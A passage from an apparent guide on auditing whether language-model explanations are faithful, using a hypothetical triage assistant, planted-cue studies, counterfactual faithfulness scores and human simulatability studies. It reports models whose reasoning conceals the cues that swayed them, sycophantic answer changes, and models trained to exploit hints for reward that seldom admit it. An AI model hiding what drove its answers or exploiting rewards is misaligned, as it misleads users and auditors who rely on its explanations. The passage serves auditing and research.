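Reasoning models are language models that learn to write long chains of thought through training that rewards correct results. Chua and Evans compared three of them with ordinary models from the same period. The table shows how often the models' reasoning attributed a change of answer to the cue.

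| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Black square beside one answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| User replies, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

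The reasoning models did much better, but the last row, where the user pushes back, is a concern for the triage company. Pushback is the most natural cue in the table, and no model's reasoning gave it as the reason for changing the answer.

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary training discourages such admissions. Developers often train models with a second model that scores whole responses, including their reasoning. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score responses this way, it gave higher scores to those that hid the cue than to those that admitted it. This evidence is indirect because they didn't have access to the scoring models that developers used.

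Chen, Benton and colleagues reported lower rates later that year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six types of hint in exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length does not indicate honesty. When models were trained to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

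Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For sycophancy hints, which are closest to the triage case, the average across models was 53.9%.

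The choice of classifier accounts for some of the variation. Three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 cases. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rate of 54% is hard to interpret if two classifiers barely agree on which cases count toward it, so an auditor should have people label a sample by hand.

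Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer text separately for keywords that indicate acknowledgement of the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of cases in the reasoning but only about 28.6% in the final text. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that a short final answer leaves most things out. In either case, if the triage company shows users and auditors only the final text, a good result for the hidden reasoning is not evidence about the explanations the company cites.

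### Explanations that mention everything

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues proposed a simpler version of the planted-cue test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). Testers insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A bare mention is enough to pass, unlike with Chua and Evans' judge. Siegel, Heess and colleagues point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that a model could therefore get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation. To be informative, explanations have to mention influential parts of the input more often than unimportant ones.

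A second weakness is that the test treats every effect as all or nothing. An edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

Siegel and colleagues' alternative, the correlational counterfactual test, addresses both problems. For each edit i, testers record the impact Iᵢ, which is how far the edit moved the model's probabilities, and the mention Mᵢ, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if not. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two, where Ī and M̄ are averages:

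score = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1, and explanations that mention everything or mention things at random get no credit. The impact is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability:

I = ½ Σ |P_before(answer) − P_after(answer)|

In one example, the model had to judge whether "The horses are scrawny" followed from a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. The impact of the insertion is half the sum of these two changes, or about 0.70. The new explanation counts as mentioning the inserted word because it read, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

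The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders. On common-sense questions, explanations from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, omitted an influential word in 24.1% of cases, the best result on any of the three datasets. But those explanations repeated much of the question, and the correlation was only 0.083. On sentence pairs like the one about the horses, the model's explanations omitted influential words slightly more often (29.3%), but the correlation was higher, at 0.411.

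### The triage numbers

Suppose the triage company's testers take 200 messages that contain the user's opinion, remove the opinion and run the assistant again. The answer flips in 20 of them. The company said its explanations never mention opinions, but a few in this sample do.

| | Explanation mentions the opinion | Explanation doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flipped | 5 | 15 | 20 |
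| Answer stayed the same | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The explanations mention the opinion in 25% of the flips and in 5% of the other cases. If mentions were unrelated to flips, five or more of the 14 mentions would fall among the flips in fewer than 1 in 100 such samples. So the explanations carry some information about the opinion's influence.

The explanations give very little information about which answers will flip, though. An auditor who hasn't seen them should expect 10% of answers to flip. Among answers whose explanations don't mention the opinion, 15 out of 186 flip, or 8%. The company asks people to be reassured when an explanation doesn't mention the opinion, but this lowers the risk by only two percentage points.

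Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, offer a version of the correlational test for testers who can't see probabilities. It replaces the impact with 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip, and it closely tracks the original score. For the triage case it gives

(5 × 171 − 15 × 9) / √(20 × 180 × 14 × 186) = 0.24.

This score depends on how common flips are, as Siegel and colleagues show. If the explanations mentioned the opinion at the same two rates but half of all answers flipped, the score would be 0.28. If only 1% flipped, it would be 0.09. Two assistants with equally informative explanations can get very different scores because one is easier to sway. The score also tends to be higher for short explanations when flips are rare, because mentions of harmless words then lower it a lot.

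To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues ask the model for explanations of several lengths and plot the mention rate among flips against the rate among non-flips. The area under the curve is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones. With only one length, the triage assistant gets 0.60. Reporting the two rates, 25% among flips and 5% among non-flips, is simpler and probably more useful to an auditor.

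The opinion may not have caused all 20 flips. If resending an identical message changed the answer 1% of the time, about two of the flips would be noise, and the rest would still be strong evidence against the company's claim of independence. If it changed the answer 5% of the time, ten could be noise, and the evidence against the claim would be much weaker. The explanations would then look better, because they would mention the opinion in roughly 4.5 of the ten real flips. Twenty flips are also too few to estimate the rate of mentions precisely. Even without that noise, a 95% interval around the 25% runs from about 11% to 47%.

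The table also doesn't show which way the answers moved. The testers have this information and should report it, because fifteen unexplained changes from "urgent" to "not urgent" are far more dangerous than fifteen in the other direction.

### Measuring whole concepts

The triage test checks one factor that the testers chose in advance. Matton and colleagues' method covers every concept in a question, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results. A second language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with each one changed or removed. Testers then compare how much each concept affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it.

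Let x be the question and C a concept in it, and let k be the number of rewritten versions x′ that alter C. The causal effect of C is

CE(x, C) = (1/k) Σ D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x)),

where the sum runs over the k rewritten versions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero if they are identical. The explanation-implied effect is how often explanations present C as a reason, averaged over the original question and its rewrites:

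EE(x, C) = (1/(k + 1)) Σ P(explanation cites C | version of x).

The faithfulness of the explanations for x is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in x.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to choose who is "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as an option.

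| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which barely affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. Its score was −0.34. Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and attributed this to the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues think safety training made the models cautious about social class, and the explanations didn't mention this caution.

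GPT-3.5's score was 0.72, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, the concept with the second-largest influence on its answers. A correlation can be high even if the explanations omit the factor that a safety claim is about. The triage company could therefore report a good overall score even if the user's opinion swayed many answers and the explanations didn't mention it. The company would need to report how much the opinion influenced the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it.

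On 30 medical licensing questions, the average score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals were wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so these figures don't support a ranking. The individual cases are more informative. In a question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on the answer. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were less than a third as large.

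Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the language model doing the rewriting sometimes made mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. In real triage messages, opinions and symptoms are strongly correlated.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model's answer and explanation might be consistent even if the computations that produced them had little in common. They say one would have to look inside the model to know whether an explanation is faithful, and even then it is unclear how similar the two computations would need to be.

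Researchers ran eight existing tests and one of their own on the same 11 models, and the results differed widely. On one dataset, the share of explanations from Llama 2 7B that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, a small and very weak model, passed the suggested-answer test in 99% to 100% of cases on three datasets. It passed because the suggestions didn't affect its answers, and this version of the test counted unaffected answers as passes. An auditor who reads "99% faithful" should check whether the percentage is based only on answers that changed.

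Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. It reflects the model's workings more closely, but they say that it too measures self-consistency.

Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that if changing an input changes the output, testers have learned something about how the model reached its answer, because the answer depended on that input. An explanation can be right or wrong about that dependence. They added that examining a model's internals can also mislead, since one well-known method for identifying what a model "knows" often detected irrelevant features.

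I think Siegel and colleagues are right about claims like the triage company's, which concern only whether one input affects the answer. If removing the opinion reliably flips an answer and the explanation cites only symptoms, the explanation has left out a real cause, whatever the internal computation looks like. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is stronger when an explanation passes the test. Passing shows that the explanation matched the model's behaviour on the edits testers tried, and a claim about the model's aims would need more evidence.

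### Mentioning a cue and reporting its influence

Suppose the assistant writes, "You think you pulled a muscle, but numbness in the arm needs urgent attention." This mentions the user's opinion but suggests that it didn't affect the answer. If the assistant instead writes, "Since you believe it's a pulled muscle, rest and see how it feels," it gives the opinion as a reason for its advice. A search for the word "muscle" would find both replies without distinguishing them.

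*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can pass the planted-cue test by mentioning a cue that didn't drive the answer. An explanation can also fail by omitting the cue while accurately describing the rest of the reasoning. The paper would call such an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank add that nobody should expect a model to report a cue it doesn't recognise.

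Better labelling solves the first half of the problem. Chua and Evans' judge already requires a statement in the reasoning that the cue changed the answer. The triage testers could similarly sort explanations into those that cite the opinion as a reason, those that mention and dismiss it, and those that don't mention it. If all five mentions among the flips were dismissals, the 25% would become 0%, and those five explanations would be more misleading than ones that didn't mention the opinion.

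The point about incompleteness is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help the company, whose argument assumes that anything the explanations omit had no influence on the answer.

### Planted cues and ordinary questions

Planted cues, such as citing a Stanford professor or putting a black square next to the right answer, are convenient because testers know exactly what they added and which answer it favours. But real users rarely include such cues, so good results with them may not carry over to the many other things that influence a model.

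The most direct evidence comes from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, in which Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write more informative reasoning. A second language model, the simulator, reads the target model's reasoning on one input and predicts the target model's answer to a related input. Training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to correct predictions, and the target model rewrites reasoning that doesn't.

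In one setting, the related question was the original with a cue removed, and the training improved the simulator's score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with under 3% false alarms. In the other setting, the related questions were more varied, such as asking for the least of something when the original asked for the most. The gain there was about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets it came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning.

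*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as evidence that strong results with planted hints may overstate general performance. That is plausible, but the two gains from training, 35 and 2, are on different scales. The first is a change in the G-mean, which is √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared). The second is a change in plain accuracy, which started at 70% to 80% on several datasets and so had less room to rise. Neither gain measures how faithful the reasoning was. Hase and Potts provide stronger evidence because they saw no transfer between the two settings, so a model that learns to report planted cues has not learned to explain itself in general.

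Their training also doesn't stop the model from relying on the cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. After training, the model reasoned that most people would call it wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and answered that it was fine. This is an excellent explanation, but if the triage assistant wrote something similar about chest pain, its faithful account would show that the company's claim was false.

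The objection about artificial cues is weaker in the triage case than in most, because users do state their opinions and the claim is about those opinions. Testers can edit real messages instead of inventing cues. They should still vary the wording. Hase and Potts' training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, most of which relied on words like "not" or "incorrect". "I think I pulled a muscle" and "It's definitely not my heart" push the assistant in the same direction, but a good result on the first may not carry over to the second.

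## Running a study of whether people can predict the model

In Hase and Potts' training, a language model read the explanations and predicted the answers. A study can put people in that role to test whether explanations improve their understanding of the target model. But people can predict a model well for reasons unrelated to its explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two protocols to deal with this problem, which later researchers have either followed or disputed.

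### Two protocols

The forward simulation protocol has four phases.

1. Participants study 16 inputs with the correct answers and the target model's answers, but no explanations.
2. They put these examples away and predict the model's answers to 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation of each answer.
4. They predict the answers to the same new inputs as in phase 2, still without seeing explanations for those inputs.

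The simulatability gain is their accuracy in phase 4 minus their accuracy in phase 2.

In the counterfactual protocol, participants see an input, the correct answer, the model's answer and an altered version of the input, and they predict the model's answer to the altered version. They then repeat the task on the same items with an explanation of the model's answer to each original input. There is no separate learning phase. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) is one of several recent papers to use this protocol for language models.

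Counterfactual simulation suits the triage company's claim better. Suppose a user writes, "Dull ache in my chest since this morning, I think I pulled a muscle," and the assistant answers no. The altered message ends with "I think it's my heart" instead. A nurse who has read an explanation citing only the mild symptoms should predict another no. If the assistant actually follows the user's opinion, it will answer yes, and the explanation will have led her to a wrong prediction.

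Both protocols need a short list of possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that when a model writes summaries or free-text medical advice, an explanation can't let anyone predict the exact output. The triage testers should therefore ask nurses to predict only the model's yes or no, not its wording.

### Four controls

Without the right controls, a study may report a gain that the explanations didn't cause. Hase and Bansal used four.

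Hase and Bansal used different inputs for explanation and testing, because an explanation may reveal the model's answer. LIME, a popular feature-attribution method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input and displays the formula's predicted output along with the scores. Someone who sees a LIME explanation of a test input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal count three earlier studies that used the same inputs for both. The problem is worse for self-explanations, which usually begin with the answer. Deleting the answer doesn't help much, since a reason such as "numbness in the arm can be a sign of a heart attack" also reveals it.

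The round without explanations is also a control, because people learn from the examples alone. Before seeing any explanation, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 63% of the model's answers on text and 71% on tables of personal data, against 50% for guessing. Researchers who measured accuracy only at the end could have attributed those 13 or 21 points above chance to the explanations.

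Participants who know the subject can also score well without understanding the model. The text model was right about 81% of the time, so a participant who always gave the correct answer would have predicted about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs on which the model was right half the time, which reduces this strategy's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, half the alterations changed the model's answer, so always predicting "no change" also scored 50%.

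The triage company needs this control because nurses know a lot of medicine and a good assistant makes few mistakes. But it takes a lot of work, since if the assistant is wrong on 2% of messages, the testers will have to check about 800 to find 16 errors. The balanced set also won't resemble ordinary traffic, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how often nurses would predict the assistant correctly at work.

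Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they can skip items, a very narrow explanation looks excellent. Suppose an explanation's rule covers only 10 of 100 messages and predicts 95% of those correctly. People who answer only when the rule applies score 95%, but if they also have to guess on the other 90 messages, they score about 55% overall.

### What 32 students could predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with different data and a different explanation method, and exclusions left 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One target model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's census-style record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

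The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed up to five words or facts with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the model almost always gives the same answer when a certain word is present. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that would flip the answer. Prototype showed the most similar stored example and the features that made it similar. Composite combined all four.

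The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.25 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.53 ± 8.6** |
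| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. The 20 comparisons overlap, because every response counts once under text or tables and again under forward or counterfactual. If none of the explanations had helped, chance alone would still produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons on average, so two is not many. A strict correction for 20 comparisons would require a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) below 0.0025, and the two results have p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. Both deserve a follow-up study, but neither is reliable enough to cite in a safety case.

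Each bold figure also averages results from different tests. LIME's gain on tables combines forward and counterfactual simulation, and Prototype's counterfactual gain combines text and tables. Prototype is itself a classifier that explains its own answers, so the triage company couldn't attach it to an existing assistant.

However, the table is poor evidence that explanations don't work. Most conditions had about four people, so the intervals are very wide. The result for Decision Boundary on text is compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11. Hase and Bansal themselves advise treating the results cautiously.

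An explanation may not apply to the input whose answer people have to predict. In one example, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but judged an altered version beginning "A teary film" negative. Anchor's explanation of the original answer was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence didn't contain that word, so the explanation gave students no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right after students saw the explanations.

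Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict usefulness. On tables, Prototype got the lowest average rating (4.2), while Composite got one of the highest (5.1) but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction, so a modest link is possible. An auditor should still give little weight to users' survey reports that explanations helped them understand the assistant.

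### Practice, attention and three image tasks

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, reasoning that nothing else changed. But participants had also had more practice and were seeing the same items for the second time. Colin, Fel and colleagues argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that this fixed order can heavily bias the results. They also consider showing participants the correct answers unnecessary and a possible source of bias.

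Colin and colleagues instead assigned each person to a single condition. One group saw a placebo, a heat-map of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the model. If heat-maps only make people look harder at the examples, this group should improve too. A team that prefers before-and-after testing could similarly add a group that does both rounds without seeing explanations, then subtract that group's improvement to remove the effect of practice.

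Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without explanations. Students in Hase and Bansal's study had complained that it was hard to remember what they had learned, so Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the examples. Their Utility score is participants' accuracy after studying with explanations divided by accuracy after studying without them, combined over the three sessions, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help.

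| Task | Placebo | Range for six real methods | Significantly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.06 to 1.34 | Grad-CAM, Occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.05 to 1.13 | Raw gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.94 | 0.90 to 1.00 | None |

The husky model had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM heatmaps, which mark the regions that contributed to the model's answer, raised participants' accuracy in the last session from 62.9% to 84.1%. This is the best result for explanations in these studies, and it involves a single visible cue that the model shouldn't be using. The user's opinion in the triage case is the same kind of cue.

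The results were less encouraging on the fox task, where no method helped. Colin and colleagues chose this task to test whether explanations help people understand a model's failures, so half the pictures were ones the model got wrong. They suggest that a heat-map shows where to look but not what matters there. It might highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the model was responding to their size or shape. In support, they found that heat-maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

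The placebo never helped much, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the gains on huskies and leaves. But the placebo group did slightly better on leaves than the group given no explanation, so Colin and colleagues go too far in concluding that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. Raw gradients tied for best on leaves but tied for worst on huskies, so a developer can't cite a method's success on one task as evidence that it works on another.

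### Choosing among four explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a photograph with explanations for four possible classes, without the classes' names, and picked the class they thought the model had chosen. In another, they used the same explanations to pick the class they thought was correct. The table gives the results for photographs of birds, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

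| Explanation | Task | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pick the model's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Grad-CAM | Pick the correct answer | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | Pick the model's answer | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| BagNet | Pick the correct answer | 45.6% | 32.0% |

BagNet is an image classifier that builds a heat-map for every class and always chooses the class with the strongest one. The explanations therefore contained the model's answer, but participants still got it wrong at least half the time. A leaked answer inflates the score only if people can read it, and BagNet's four heat-maps looked too similar for participants to do so.

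Asking people to pick the correct answer is closer to testing whether explanations help them catch errors, and it doesn't test simulation. When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM explanations did barely better than chance. Neither task measures a simulatability gain, because Kim and colleagues compared results with chance and not with a round without explanations. They left out that round because, without class names, it would have contained no relevant information.

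Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE's questions about classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. HIVE asked participants for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means. It also sorted the stored parts by class and hid how strongly each one matched, which Davoodi and colleagues call the opposite of how many of these classifiers work. Participants were therefore following a different procedure from the model's.

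This criticism weakens HIVE's evidence about two such classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. When the model was right, participants picked the correct answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. The criticism hardly affects the table above, which involves neither ratings nor stored parts. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points, but participants had to make only the last two decisions. A score from such a study applies to the simplified explanation, so a company whose users see the full version would need to test that version.

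### Letting people edit the input

Someone who has seen only a few dozen examples may not be able to predict a whole model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) asked people to change the model's answer as well as predict it. The models labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't rely on their own judgement. One model was a simple formula that adds up word weights, and the other was BERT, an early language model from Google.

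For each of 20 training reviews, participants guessed the label, saw the answer and an explanation, and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident. They could not change the experience it described. The model's answer and the explanation updated as they typed, and they made 7.5 edits per review on average. After every two training reviews, they did a test review without explanations, which made it easier to remember what they had learned.

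The study had 173 participants, with about 25 in each group. These results are for BERT, and the last two columns come from the test reviews.

| Explanation during training | Labels predicted correctly | Labels flipped by editing | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
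| Word weights from a simple imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and a list of 40 key words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved predictions, even though participants could try any edit. But the list of key words more than doubled the number of labels they flipped. The other differences in editing on the test reviews were not significant at the 5% level. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn that certain words push the model toward one label without learning how all the words combine. A prediction test may miss this partial knowledge.

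Results for the word-weight model were weaker. The weights didn't significantly improve predictions of that model either, although researchers usually consider it easy to understand. On test reviews, participants who had seen the weights lowered its confidence by 3 points more than those who hadn't. The paper reports this difference as significant, but one of its analyses gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

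An editing study would suit the triage claim. Testers could ask nurses to flip the assistant's answer by rewriting only the user's opinion. If the flip recurs when testers resend the original and edited messages, it is direct evidence against the claim, whether or not the nurse could have predicted it. Comparing nurses who have seen the explanations with nurses who haven't would show whether the explanations help people find such cases. The company's explanations might well make these cases harder to find, since they cite only symptoms and so give nurses no reason to suspect that the opinion matters.

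### Newer studies and older models

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more correct explanations lead to better predictions. They showed 200 people curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. In fact, the researchers used a simple rule based on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was. Each explanation was a heat-map highlighting part of the curve, which they shifted so that it overlapped the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They could show the heat-map during the test without giving away the answer because it indicated where the feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

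After 20 training curves with feedback, the groups whose explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% accurate predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the answers correctly, respectively, where chance was 50%. The group with perfect explanations did significantly better than the 70% and 55% groups, but its comparison with the 85% group was inconclusive. That group was split between people who did very well and people who did barely better than guessing, and only 14 of the 51 could say what the pattern was. A small simulatability gain therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because many people can't use even a perfectly accurate one.

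Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether an explanation is fully correct, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, first without and then with its self-explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models, but for people the gain was about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Even with 700 independent answers from each of two separate groups, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would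 be about 5 percentage points either way.

| Study | People | Target model | Did explanations improve predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | Small text and table classifiers | In 2 of 20 comparisons |
| Arora and colleagues | 173 | Word-weight formula and BERT | No, but some helped with editing |
| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 | Image classifiers | In two of three tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | 950 | Image classifiers | No unexplained comparison |
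| Baer and colleagues | 200 | A fixed rule | More accurate ones did better |
| Hong and Roth | 28 | GPT-4 | By 2 points, within the margin of error |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns small or old classifiers that sort inputs into a few categories. Of the roughly 2,500 people in these studies, only the 28 in Hong and Roth's study predicted a model that writes its own explanations, and that model, GPT-4, dates from 2023. The evidence is a good guide to designing a study, but it reveals little about whether self-explanations from current models help people predict them. Human studies of current models may well remain scarce, because human studies are hard to scale and, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, researchers have begun to use language models in place of people.

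### How many people to recruit

Suppose nurses predict 70% of the triage assistant's answers without explanations, and the testers want to detect a rise to 79%. One group will see explanations and the other won't. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the study's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions. With p₁ and p₂ as the two accuracies, the number of independent responses each group needs is

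n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.210 + 0.166) / 0.0081, or about 364. A slightly more exact version gives 367, so the testers should plan for about 370.

It would be a mistake to get these by asking 19 nurses 20 questions each. Some nurses are better at this than others, so 20 answers from one person contain less information than 20 answers from different people. If each person gives m responses and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same person, the required number of responses goes up by a factor of

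1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each person gives 20 responses and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The testers then need about 716 responses per group, or 36 people.

The result depends heavily on the correlation, and 0.05 may be optimistic. In Baer and colleagues' group with perfect explanations, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.237. If everyone had been equally able, chance alone would have produced about 0.103. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.22. In the group with the least accurate heat-maps, where almost everyone was guessing, the same calculation gives about 0.01. The correlation is likely to be high when explanations help some people a lot and others not at all, which may well happen in a successful study.

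| Correlation within a person | People per group, 20 responses each | People per group, 100 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 53 | 40 |
| 0.22 | 95 | 84 |

If answers from the same nurse are highly correlated, asking each nurse five times as many questions only slightly reduces the number of nurses needed. A small pilot study can provide a rough estimate of this correlation before the testers decide how many nurses to recruit.

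Baer and colleagues underestimated the standard deviation when they planned their study. They assumed it would be 0.173 and calculated that 50 people per group would let them detect a difference of 8.6 points with a one-sided test. The actual standard deviation in their two best groups was larger, which raised the detectable difference to about 10 points. Those two groups differed by 6.6 points, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the difference was real.

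Responses to the same message are also related. If all the nurses see the same 20 messages, the result may depend on a few odd ones, and recruiting more nurses won't fix that. To account for this, Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling both the people and the items. Arora and colleagues divided participants into five cohorts, each with different test reviews. The triage testers should do something similar, because their claim is about messages in general.

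The testers should also decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. Baer and colleagues set this at 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. Comparing 70% overlap with 55%, they detected no fall and ruled out a large one. Comparing 100% with 85%, they detected no fall but couldn't rule out a large one. To report that its explanations don't make nurses' predictions worse, the triage company needs to pass the second kind of test, which a study too small to detect any harm would fail.

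## Choosing the test inputs and computing the score

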